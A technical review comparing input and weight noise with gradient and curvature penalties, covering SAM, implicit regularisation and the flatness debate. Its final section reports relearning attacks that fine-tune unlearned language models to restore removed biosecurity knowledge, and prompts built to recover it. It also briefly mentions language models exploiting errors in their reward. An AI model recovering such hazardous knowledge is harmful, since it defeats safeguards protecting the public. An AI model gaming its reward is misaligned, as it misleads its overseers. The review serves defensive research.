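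This argument holds only if the noise is small, there is plenty of data, the network is flexible enough to represent the average label, and training reaches the minimum. Earlier in training, the second-derivative term is still present, so the two objectives differ. Bishop warns against minimising the full expression directly because it is not guaranteed to have a lower bound. An output that bends sharply in the right direction wherever there is an error can make it very negative.

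He also gives a third route, which leads to the same network as the other two when σ is small. It consists of training without noise or a penalty and then correcting the weights once. The correction is −σ² times the inverse of the loss's Hessian times the gradient of the penalty, both taken with respect to the weights.

Bishop showed that training with noise penalises the Jacobian J of the network f. This differs from penalising the loss gradient, which for squared error is Jᵀ(f(x) − y) and is therefore zero wherever the fit is perfect, however large J is. Researchers often shorten Bishop's result to the claim that noise training penalises the loss gradient. Finlay and Oberman, for example, call noise training "equivalent to squared ℓ2 norm gradient regularization", and therefore expect their loss-gradient penalty to give similar robustness.

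Take a network with one input and one output that fits a label exactly and has a slope of 3 there. At σ = 0.5, noise adds 0.125 × 9, or about 1.13, to the loss, while the loss-gradient penalty adds nothing. The shorthand therefore misses all of the added loss at an exact fit, which is where the Jacobian formula is most accurate.

### The version for classifiers

Most classifiers use the log loss instead of squared error. Let p hold the predicted probabilities and J the derivatives of the class scores. After we drop the second-derivative terms, noise adds

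$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J\Big).$$

Bishop derived the version for separate yes-or-no outputs. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) gives the version above, for classes whose probabilities add up to 1. The dropped terms average to zero if the predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies. In a ReLU network, these terms are zero almost everywhere because the network's scores are piecewise linear.

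The matrix in the middle makes the noise penalty depend on how certain the network is. With two classes, let p be the probability of the correct class and D the input gradient of the difference between the two scores. The noise penalty is (σ²/2)p(1 − p)‖D‖², while the squared norm of the loss's input gradient is (1 − p)²‖D‖².

| Probability of the correct class | Weight on ‖D‖² under noise | Weight on ‖D‖² in the squared loss gradient |
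|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Both weights shrink as the network becomes confident, but the noise weight shrinks much more slowly. At a probability of 0.99, it is 99 times as large as the other.

The shorthand does hold for the log loss in one case, when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies. Suppose the network gives the first class probability p, and that class is correct a share p of the time. The squared loss gradient then has weight (1 − p)² when the first class is correct and p² otherwise, which averages to p(1 − p). Noise training and a squared loss-gradient penalty of strength σ²/2 therefore agree on average over the data. They differ once the network has memorised its training labels. If it gives 0.99 to the correct class on every training image, that class is correct 100% of the time, not 99%, and the last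 row of the table applies.

Camuto and colleagues tested how much of the effect of noise the formula captures, using a more general version with noise on the input and on every hidden layer. In untrained six-layer networks, the penalty was larger than all the remaining terms combined at noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. At a variance of 0.1, networks trained with the penalty had similar test losses throughout training to networks trained with the noise itself.

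This supports the formula as a description of noise training, though "larger than the remainder" is a weak test and 100 steps is early in training. For classifiers, they simplified the penalty by ignoring products between different rows of J. In their measurements, these products mattered more for the input than for the hidden layers. Like a plain Jacobian penalty, the simplified version can penalise changes that don't affect the answer.

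### Limits on the averaged function

The discussion so far concerns noise in the training objective. Averaging the prediction itself over noise bounds its slope and curvature, with no assumption about the network. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, such as one that equals 1 where the base network returns class A and 0 elsewhere. Define its average as ĥ(x) = E[h(x + η)].

Moving x moves the centre of the noise, so we can differentiate the Gaussian density instead of h. Choose a direction u of length 1 and let s = uᵀη/σ, which is a standard normal variable. The slope and curvature of ĥ along u are

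$$u^\top\nabla\hat h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,h(x+\eta)\big], \qquad u^\top\nabla^2\hat h\,u = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s^2-1)\,h(x+\eta)\big].$$

To make the slope as large as possible, set h to 1 where s is positive and to 0 where it is negative. With φ for the standard normal density, this gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\int_0^\infty s\,\varphi(s)\,ds = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{0.40}{\sigma}.$$

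*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) does this calculation for σ = 1. The curvature is largest when h is 1 wherever s² − 1 is positive, which is when s is below −1 or above 1, and 0 in between. This gives a maximum of 2φ(1)/σ², about 0.48/σ². Swapping the zeros and ones gives the same limit for downward curvature. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proves a looser limit of 1/σ².

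At σ = 0.5, the slope can't exceed 0.80 and the curvature can't exceed 1.94. The first example had a slope of 1 and a curvature of 4, so no probability averaged at that noise level could behave like it. (A log loss computed from the averaged probability still could, because the logarithm is very steep near zero.)

No function reaches both limits at the same point. Reaching the slope limit at x requires a flat boundary through x, which makes the curvature of ĥ zero there. To reach the curvature limit, x must be in the middle of a band 2σ wide, where the slope is zero.

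The slope limit is tighter when the vote is lopsided, and the Lipschitz proof of the certified radius relies on this. For σ = 1, *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) gives the exact limit as φ(Φ⁻¹(ĥ)).

These limits apply only to ĥ. The derivation never differentiates h, so h can jump from 0 to 1 with an infinite slope, and averaging doesn't change h itself.

Penalties, by contrast, smooth the network itself, but training applies them only at or near the training images. In an extreme case, a staircase-shaped function that is flat at every training image and jumps only between them has a gradient penalty of zero.

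The two kinds of smoothness can reinforce each other. If h itself has Lipschitz constant L, it can't jump from 0 to 1, and its Gaussian average is steepest when h is a linear ramp. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* sets up the problem of finding this maximum slope, and the solution is L(2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1). For L = 1 and σ = 0.5, the maximum slope is 0.68, compared with 0.80 without the Lipschitz assumption. Using this bound in a certificate requires a proven value of L, which a gradient penalty does not provide.

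### Where the approximations fail

The trace formula can be inaccurate when the noise is large. The one-dimensional loss x + 1 − cos 2x has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 4 at x = 0, like the first example, but it is wavy instead of quadratic. Averaging over noise at x = 0 adds exactly 1 − e^(−2σ²) to the loss, while the trace formula gives 2σ².

| σ | Trace formula | Exact increase |
|---|---|---|
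| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

Once the noise spans a full oscillation of the loss, adding more has almost no further effect, but the effect predicted by the small-noise formula keeps growing. Certified smoothing normally uses σ between 0.25 and 1 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Whether that is small enough for the formula to hold depends on how quickly the network's loss varies with its input, so we can't assume that training with this much noise is equivalent to a Jacobian penalty.

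*An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) gives a description that also works for large noise. Training with noise replaces the target function by its average over the noise. Suppose the correct output jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 and the inputs are spread evenly. With σ = 0.5, the network's target rises gradually, and at x = 0.25 it is 0.69 instead of 1.

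Reed and colleagues add that noise training needs many more presentations of the data to average out the randomness. A penalty gives the same value every time, but the effect of noise varies from copy to copy. In the first two-dimensional example, a single noisy copy raises the loss by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

Noise training responds to nearby kinks in the loss that the exact derivatives at a point do not capture. Suppose the loss is max(0, x), a single ReLU unit, and x = −0.1. The slope and second derivative are both zero, so the trace formula and both exact penalties are zero too. Yet noise with σ = 0.5 raises the average loss by 0.15, because some noisy copies of x fall above the kink at 0, and an attacker who can shift x by up to 0.5 can raise the loss by 0.4. For a ReLU network with squared error, the trace equals the squared Jacobian norm almost everywhere,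 even when the fit is poor, but neither quantity includes the effect of the kinks.

**Finite differences.** Replacing a derivative with a difference over a step h brings nearby kinks into the penalty, but makes the result depend on h. In the first example, multiplying the budget of 0.5 by the difference quotient along the gradient gives 0.51 for h = 0.01, almost the same as the exact gradient penalty, and 1.0 for h = 0.5, which is the true worst case.

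When h equals ε, the loss plus ε times the quotient equals the loss at the point that a single attack step reaches. An unsquared finite-difference penalty therefore moves from a pure gradient penalty to single-step adversarial training as h increases to ε. Finlay and Oberman square the quotient and use a small h, so their method stays close to a pure gradient penalty.

A larger step can miss curvature. On the wavy loss above, the change in slope divided by h is 4 for a tiny step, 3.4 at h = 0.5 and 1.8 at h = 1. At h = 1.57 it is zero, because the loss has bent up and then back, returning the slope to its starting value. Two curvature penalties with different steps can therefore rank the same networks differently.

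### The same minimum by different routes

Bishop's equivalence concerns the minimum and does not describe how training reaches it. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) analyses how regularisers change the training gradient in networks with one hidden layer. For data that vary strongly in one direction and less in the others, the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights consists mostly of two parts, one aligned with the network's current errors and the other with the dominant direction in the data.

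Sonthalia and colleagues found that strong input noise, with a variance of 100, weakened the data-aligned part and made the error-aligned part stand out on MNIST. A Jacobian penalty with a strength of 100,000 had the opposite effect on features that a pretrained network had extracted from CIFAR-10 images.

This is not evidence against Bishop, because their Jacobian holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the first-layer weights, not the inputs, which makes their penalty different from his, and because their noise is far from small. A direct test would compare small input noise with a penalty on the input Jacobian in the same network. The closest experiment is by Camuto and colleagues, who also tracked the trace of the Hessian with respect to the weights and found that it followed a similar course under noise and under the penalty.

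## What changes when the weights are smoothed instead of the inputs?

Each of the three methods can also act on a network's weights θ, with the data held fixed. Let g and H now be the gradient and Hessian of the loss ℓ(θ) with respect to the weights, and let u be the unit vector along g. When the changes are small, the methods add the following terms to the loss:

- Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ: about $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$;
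- gradient penalty: $\rho\,\|g\|_2$;
- curvature penalty: about $\gamma\mu\,\|Hu\|_2$, where μ is the distance between the two points at which it compares gradients.

Guozhong An studied weight noise in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (1996). Zhao, Zhang and Hu developed a practical form of the gradient penalty in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022).

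The formulas look the same as for inputs, but all training examples share one set of weights. The loss ℓ(θ) is therefore an average over the data, and a change to the weights affects every example at once.

Training also drives the weight gradient towards zero, but not the input gradient. At the bottom of a valley in the loss, the weight gradient is zero however steep the valley is. A weight-gradient penalty is therefore zero at every minimum, and can only influence which minimum training reaches. It favours shallow valleys during training because the gradient at a distance r from the bottom of a valley with curvature k has size kr.

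### From sharpness-aware minimization to a gradient penalty

The best-known method for smoothing weights, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), comes from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. It is adversarial training with the attack on the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} \ell(\theta+\delta).$$

Finding the exact worst δ would take too long, so SAM replaces the loss with its straight-line approximation ℓ(θ) + gᵀδ. The worst change is then a step of length ρ along the gradient, δ = ρu. Substituting it gives

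$$\ell(\theta+\rho u) \;\approx\; \ell(\theta)+\rho\,\|g\|_2+\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\,u^\top H u .$$

The first two terms on the right are the gradient penalty, so to first order the two methods are the same. SAM uses the loss at the shifted point itself, which also includes the curvature along the gradient.

The shifted point depends on θ through u, so the exact derivative of this loss contains the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop that part. In an early experiment, keeping it made the results worse. One training step works as follows:

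1. Compute the gradient g₁ on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg₁/‖g₁‖₂.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ there, on the same batch.
4. Go back to θ and take an ordinary downhill step, using g₂ in place of g₁.

A one-dimensional valley with loss ½kθ² shows why sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours flat minima. Ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 settles at the bottom for any curvature k below 20. SAM measures the gradient a distance ρ further up the wall, so it overshoots and ends up bouncing between the two sides. With ρ = 0.05, it bounces at a distance of 0.003 from the bottom when k is 1, 0.05 when k is 10 and 0.95 when k is 19. In a real network, bounces of that size could carry the weights out of a steep valley.

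Zhao and colleagues reach a similar update from the gradient penalty. The derivative of λ‖g‖₂ is λHu, and they estimate Hu by comparing gradients a distance r apart. The training gradient becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_1+\alpha\,g_2, \qquad \alpha=\lambda/r .$$

Ordinary training has α = 0. SAM has α = 1, which makes the strength of the penalty equal to the length of the uphill step, although there is no reason the best values of the two should be equal. In experiments on CIFAR images, test error was lowest at an α of about 0.7 or 0.8.

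Penalising the gradient norm takes two gradients per training step instead of one. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) proposes applying the penalty to only a few layers, chosen during training, to avoid most of the extra computation.

### The penalty hidden in gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent already penalises the weight gradient to some extent. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show this by comparing the steps of gradient descent with the smooth path that always runs straight downhill. With a learning rate of h, one step goes from θ to θ − hg. Following the smooth path for a time h leads to about θ − hg + ½h²Hg, because the gradient changes along the way.

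The difference is ½h²Hg. Since the derivative of ‖g‖₂² is 2Hg, we can remove this difference by letting the smooth path descend a slightly different loss,

$$\tilde\ell(\theta)=\ell(\theta)+\frac{h}{4}\,\|g\|_2^2 .$$

Gradient descent on ℓ therefore stays closer to the smooth path for ℓ̃ than to the smooth path for ℓ. In a one-dimensional valley with hk = 0.2, one step of gradient descent leaves 80% of the distance to the bottom. The smooth path for ℓ leaves 81.9%, and the smooth path for ℓ̃ leaves 80.3%.

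Barrett and Dherin predict that larger learning rates lead to flatter minima and better test accuracy, and their experiments on small image datasets support this. A larger learning rate has other effects, so they also added the squared gradient norm to the loss. This improved the test accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network, which is better evidence that the penalty itself helps.

The approximation requires a moderate learning rate. Doubling the learning rate from h to 2h should, in theory, have the same effect as keeping it at h and adding an explicit penalty of (h/4)‖g‖₂². Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, compare the two on a quadratic loss. Their formulas give the following fractions of the starting distance in a valley with curvature k:

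| hk | One step at twice the learning rate | Two steps with the explicit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | −0.80 | 0.09 |

The negative number means the step overshot to the other side. The two procedures agree only while hk is small, and Dauphin and colleagues note that in practice hk often reaches about 1 along many directions.

The result also depends on the optimiser. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) finds that when each step uses a different batch, the penalty applies to that batch's gradient. This penalty can be positive even where the average gradient is zero, because gradients from different batches can cancel out. Many networks are trained with Adam, which scales each weight's steps separately. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) proves that Adam's hidden term involves the ℓ1 norm of the gradient and typically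 makes that norm harder to reduce.

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) points out that this kind of analysis also assumes the loss gradient is analytic near the current weights, which rules out kinks. ReLU networks have many kinks, so the theory is at best a guide for them.

### Evidence that smoothing weights improves accuracy

Penalties on weights are mostly meant to improve generalisation, or performance on new data. Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with a bound on the expected loss on new data. This loss is at most the worst training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. The exact form of that term depends on details of the proof, so they replace it with the usual penalty on large weights.

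The table shows their ImageNet error rates, the share of test images the network gets wrong. SAM computes a second gradient at each step, so the first two columns compare runs that used about the same computation. The last two columns show each method's best result from training for up to 400 epochs.

| Network | Standard, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | Standard, best | SAM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
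| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.4% |

At equal computation, SAM has no advantage on the smallest network and about a one-point advantage on the largest. SAM benefits more from long training than standard training does. Between 200 and 400 epochs, ResNet-101's error rose from 20.9% to 22.3% with standard training but kept falling with SAM.

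SAM improves accuracy much more when some training labels are wrong. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 68.8% with standard training and 93.4% with SAM. With 80% changed, the figures were 26.2% and 77.9%. Standard training is a weak baseline here, but SAM also did about as well as methods designed for wrong labels.

Zhao and colleagues found further gains from choosing α separately. On ImageNet, ResNet-101 had an error of 21.97% with standard training, 21.02% with SAM and 20.53% with their method. They report an improvement up to 70% greater than SAM's, but that figure compares gains of 0.65 and 0.38 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Their method also had an extra setting to tune, which may account for part of the difference.

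The tests with α above 1 show that a small gradient norm does not guarantee a low test error. The heavier penalty soon pushed the norm close to zero, and the test error immediately rose. The final errors also differed between runs, although the gradients were nearly zero in all of them.

There is less evidence for very large networks. When Foret and colleagues fine-tuned EfficientNet-L2, one of the largest image classifiers of its time, SAM reduced its ImageNet error from 11.8% to 11.39%. In language models, researchers have recently used weight smoothing for other purposes. Fan and colleagues use SAM to make unlearning harder to reverse. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient penalty to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward.

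### Is flatness the reason?

SAM finds flatter minima. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 24 after standard training and 1.0 after SAM. It is less clear that flatness explains SAM's better accuracy.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raised the best-known objection. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights before a unit by 10 and dividing the weights after it by 10 leaves every output unchanged but can make the minimum much sharper.

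The simplest example, which Barrett and Dherin also use, is a network with two weights, a and b, and output abx. Suppose the only training example has x = 1 and target 1, so the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits this example perfectly, and all such pairs compute the same function.

| Weights (a, b) | Largest eigenvalue of H | Worst loss within a distance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
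| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.0026 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 0.125 |

By these measures, the second network is about 50 times sharper, yet it gives the same output as the first for every input, so we can't infer its accuracy on new data from its sharpness. Gradient penalties and large learning rates both favour the flatter pair here, but that doesn't change the network's predictions.

One response is to measure each weight's change relative to its size. If a and b can each change by up to a few per cent, the product ab can change by the same amount in both networks. Kwon and colleagues (2021) used this principle to build adaptive SAM, a version of SAM that is unaffected by this kind of rescaling.

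Even so, the statistical link between flatness and accuracy is disputed. Foret and colleagues cite a large 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, which compared 40 measures of a network's complexity and found that one based on sharpness correlated best with generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) tested more recent settings, including networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned transformers. Its measures of sharpness, which rescaling does not affect, did not correlate well with generalisation. They mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data.

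This weakens the usual explanation of why SAM works, though direct comparisons still show that it improves accuracy. Foret and colleagues' results also fit that explanation imperfectly. Their bound concerns one weight change shared by the whole training set, but SAM gave better test accuracy when each small group of examples had its own worst-case change.

The rescaling objection is weaker when the aim is to resist changes to the weights. In the example, a shift of 0.05 in b barely affects the first network but ruins the second. Fine-tuning both on a new target with the same learning rate would initially change the second network's output about 50 times as fast as the first's. Sharpness is therefore relevant to this aim, as long as the changes do not scale with the size of the weights.

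### Why gradient penalties and weight noise behave differently

Gradient penalties and weight noise have both had mixed success as ways to improve accuracy. Dauphin and colleagues trace their problems to a part of the Hessian that researchers often ignore. If z_k is the network's score for class k, then

$$H = J^\top H_z J + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla^2_\theta z_k ,$$

where J now holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and H_z holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The first part, the Gauss–Newton matrix, treats the network as a linear function of its weights. The second part contains the network's own curvature. It vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly, which is why many analyses leave it out.

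In the two-weight network, the gradient and the Gauss–Newton matrix are both zero at a = b = 0. Only the second part of H, which the Gauss–Newton matrix omits, shows that increasing both weights together would lower the loss.

The derivative of a gradient penalty is ρHu, and the second part of H depends heavily on the second derivative of the activation function. For ReLU, software sets that second derivative to zero everywhere, so the computed derivative of the penalty leaves out the effect of units switching on or off.

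Without a penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As Dauphin and colleagues increased ρ to 0.1, accuracy rose for GELU and fell for ReLU.

They then changed only the second derivative. In one test, they kept ReLU but replaced its missing second derivative with a smooth bump around zero, and the penalty worked nearly as well as with GELU. In the other, they set GELU's second derivative to zero, and the penalty did about as badly as with ReLU. Neither change affects the network's outputs or its ordinary gradient, so this is strong evidence for their explanation. The results also fit the earlier finding of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, whose input-gradient penalty failed with ReLU and worked with GELU.

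SAM worked with both activation functions. It compares gradients at two points a finite distance apart, so it detects units that switch on or off between them. Zhao and colleagues' update does the same. This may be why it worked on standard convolutional networks, which normally use ReLU.

Weight noise has a different problem because it adds (σ²/2)tr(H) to the loss, which penalises both parts of the Hessian. Dauphin and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which only changes the scale of σ². To separate the two parts, they compared weight noise with a penalty on tr(H) and with a penalty on the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix alone. They estimated the Gauss–Newton trace by sampling a label from the network's predicted probabilities and squaring the norm of the resulting gradient.

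The Gauss–Newton penalty improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%, while the other two penalties had little effect. By contrast, Camuto and colleagues found that when noise was added to inputs and hidden layers, a penalty without the network's second derivatives closely matched training with noise.

Dauphin and colleagues suggest that the second part of H helps choose the direction of each update, and that penalising it reduces this benefit. This explanation is less convincing for ReLU. By their own account, the second part has zeros on its diagonal in a plain ReLU network, so removing it should not change the trace. Any difference would have to come from something else, such as the normalisation layers in their networks or random error in the estimates.

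### Do flat weights protect against changed inputs?

A change to the input can have exactly the same effect as a change to the weights. Suppose the first layer multiplies the image x by a matrix W. Adding v to the image changes the result by Wv, and so does adding the matrix

$$\Delta W = \frac{W v\, x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

to the weights. The size of this weight change is ‖Wv‖₂/‖x‖₂, which is usually small because images are long vectors. A CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values of 0.5 has a length of about 28. If W does not lengthen any vector, an attack of length 0.5 corresponds to a weight change of at most 0.018, well within the usual SAM radius of 0.05.

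So if the loss on a single image stays low for all weight changes of that size, no such attack on the image can succeed. But SAM protects the average loss over many images against one shared change, while an attacker can choose a different v for every image. Raising the loss on one image by 1 adds less than 0.01 to the average over a batch of 128. The argument also applies less directly to convolutional layers, where the same few weights act on every part of the image.

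The rescaling example gives a second reason for doubt. The networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) respond identically to every change in the input, although one is far sharper than the other.

Experiments suggest that flat minima help somewhat. Wei and colleagues (2023) report in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that SAM makes image classifiers more robust than standard training does, without lowering clean accuracy. The larger learning rates described earlier, which lead to flatter minima, also made explanations of a network's predictions more stable when the image changed.

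Other evidence is indirect. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* cites a 2020 finding by Wu and colleagues that flatter minima go together with better robust accuracy on new images. The paper's own formula for the diagonal of H contains the activation's second derivative multiplied by the network's current error. This could explain why activation functions that bend very sharply produce sharp minima, but not why the measured sharpness also rises when the activation bends very little.

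Fan and colleagues tested language models on changed inputs after unlearning, using prompts designed to bring back the removed knowledge. These prompts succeeded much less often against models trained with SAM or weight noise than against a model without smoothing. Smoothness may not be the direct cause, because the training may have removed the knowledge more thoroughly. The unsmoothed model's first few output words were still close to the original model's, while the smoothed models' output differed from the start.

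## What do smoothness penalties on the weights do for language models?

Researchers have used weight smoothing in language models to make unlearning harder to reverse and to stop models from exploiting errors in their rewards. The evidence on unlearning is mixed, because most of the protection disappears when the attacker trains for longer.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose specified knowledge, such as biological facts that could help someone build a weapon, without retraining it from scratch. The developer collects a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set of other text. Training then minimises

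$$\ell_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss ℓ_r is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them.

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, but it has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it until the model is ruined. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids this. Let r be the log of a text's probability under the current model minus its log probability under the original one, and let s be the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The NPO loss is −(2/β) log s(−βr), and its derivative with respect to r is 2s(βr). The derivative starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, it is 0.24 at r = −20 and 0.01 at r = −50.

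A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few examples from the forget set. This often restores other facts that the attacker never supplied, so the model can't simply be learning them afresh. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a randomly initialised network to copy the outputs of an unlearned one. The copy behaved the same way but relearned much more slowly, which is more direct evidence that the knowledge is still in the unlearned model's weights.

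Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, include a simple model of how quickly an attack undoes unlearning. Suppose unlearning moved the weights a distance e₀ along a direction in which the attacker's loss has curvature k. Gradient descent with a learning rate of η then leaves

$$e_T = (1-\eta k)^T e_0$$

after T steps. If ηk is 0.1, only 12% of the change is left after 20 steps. If ηk is 0.001, 98% is left after 20 steps and 61% after 500. Unlearning therefore lasts longer when its changes lie in directions where the attacker's loss is flat, but a long enough attack still removes them.

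Existing unlearning methods seem to do the opposite. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning in Llama-3.1-8B mostly changed the few directions in which the model's internal activations vary most. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in those directions.

### The side-by-side comparison

Fan and colleagues compare weight noise and the two penalties with SAM and weight averaging. They smooth only the forget loss, not the retain loss. Their main experiment applies NPO to Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The forget set consists of texts on biosecurity, and the retain set comes from Wikipedia.

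The test is the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful for weapons. Unlearning effectiveness is 1 minus accuracy on these questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an effectiveness of about 0.75. A much higher score would mean that the model was avoiding the right answers.

The attacks fine-tune on 20, 40 or 60 samples from the forget set for one epoch, or on 20 samples for up to three epochs. The scores are averages over five random draws of the samples. MMLU tests general knowledge, and higher scores are better.

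| Training | MMLU | No attack | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 2 epochs | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Weight noise | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
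| SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

Weight averaging replaces the final weights with the average of several versions saved late in training. (Fan and colleagues' formula for it refers to weights from SAM training, so it is unclear whether this row shows the effect of averaging alone.)

A score of 0.37 means the attack has restored nearly all the knowledge. Every smoothing method beats plain NPO in all five attacks, and SAM is best or tied for best in each. After three epochs on 20 samples, SAM keeps about 60% of the original unlearning effect and the curvature penalty about 40%. The gradient penalty and weight noise keep less than 20%.

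SAM scores only 0.45 after one epoch on 60 samples, compared with 0.59 after three epochs on 20, although both attacks train the model on the same number of examples, counting repeats. New examples undo the unlearning faster than repeated ones, and an attacker with access to the forget set's subject matter can easily find new ones.

### Which of the three is best?

The ranking of noise, the gradient penalty and the curvature penalty depends on the attack. Noise is the best of the three against attacks that train for one epoch on 20 or 40 samples, but the worst against attacks that use 60 samples or train for two or three epochs. Noise protects on average over random directions, so it may do little about the few directions that a persistent attacker follows. But this doesn't explain why noise beats the penalties against the weakest attacks.

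The curvature penalty clearly outscores the gradient penalty only in the three-epoch attack, by 0.52 to 0.43. In the other four attacks, their scores are within 0.01 of each other. Fan and colleagues' table doesn't show the spread across the five draws, and all the scores come from one model, so the order of the two penalties could easily change with different draws or another model.

Tuning may also affect how the methods rank. Fan and colleagues searched over strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 for SAM and noise, and from 1 to 10 for the two penalties. They do not report a search over μ, the distance between the two points at which the curvature penalty compares gradients. They averaged the noise over only three random draws per training step.

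The paper reports results at different strengths only for SAM, in an experiment where a model had to forget the Harry Potter books. All the versions below forgot the books completely before the attack. The last two columns measure how much text and knowledge the attack brought back, so lower is better.

| SAM radius ρ | Retained knowledge | Exact text recovered | Knowledge recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
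| No SAM | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

In Fan and colleagues' results, a radius of 0.1 makes the model lose about a third of the knowledge it should have kept, though they describe the problem as a failure to forget effectively. On BBC news articles, the attack still recovered most of the text when SAM was used at its usual setting. SAM reduced the exact text recovered from 56.6 to 51.5, compared with 58.3 for the model before unlearning.

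The gain also depends on the unlearning method. With gradient difference, which maximises the ordinary loss on the forget set while minimising it on the retain set, SAM raised effectiveness after three epochs from 0.36 to 0.53. With representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random vector, SAM raised it only from 0.36 to 0.41. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to RMU changing only three of the model's 32 layers, while an attacker can change all of them. Applying SAM's perturbation to seven layers instead of three made the model more robust.

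### What the theory covers

SAM trains a model to withstand weight changes of length at most ρ, which is 0.01 in the main experiment. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, whose first step moves each weight by about the learning rate. At a common learning rate of 10⁻⁵, that step has a length of about 0.8 in a model with 7 billion weights, or about 80 times ρ. The min–max argument therefore does not explain SAM's resistance to a whole attack, which is an experimental finding.

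The loss that training smooths also differs from the loss that an attacker uses. An ordinary fine-tuning attack lowers the log loss on the forget set. For a single text, the gradient of the NPO loss is 2s(βr) times as long as the gradient of that log loss. Training can therefore shrink the NPO gradient just by making the text less probable, while the attacker's gradient stays large. Similarly, changing the softmax temperature can shrink an image classifier's input gradients but leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before.

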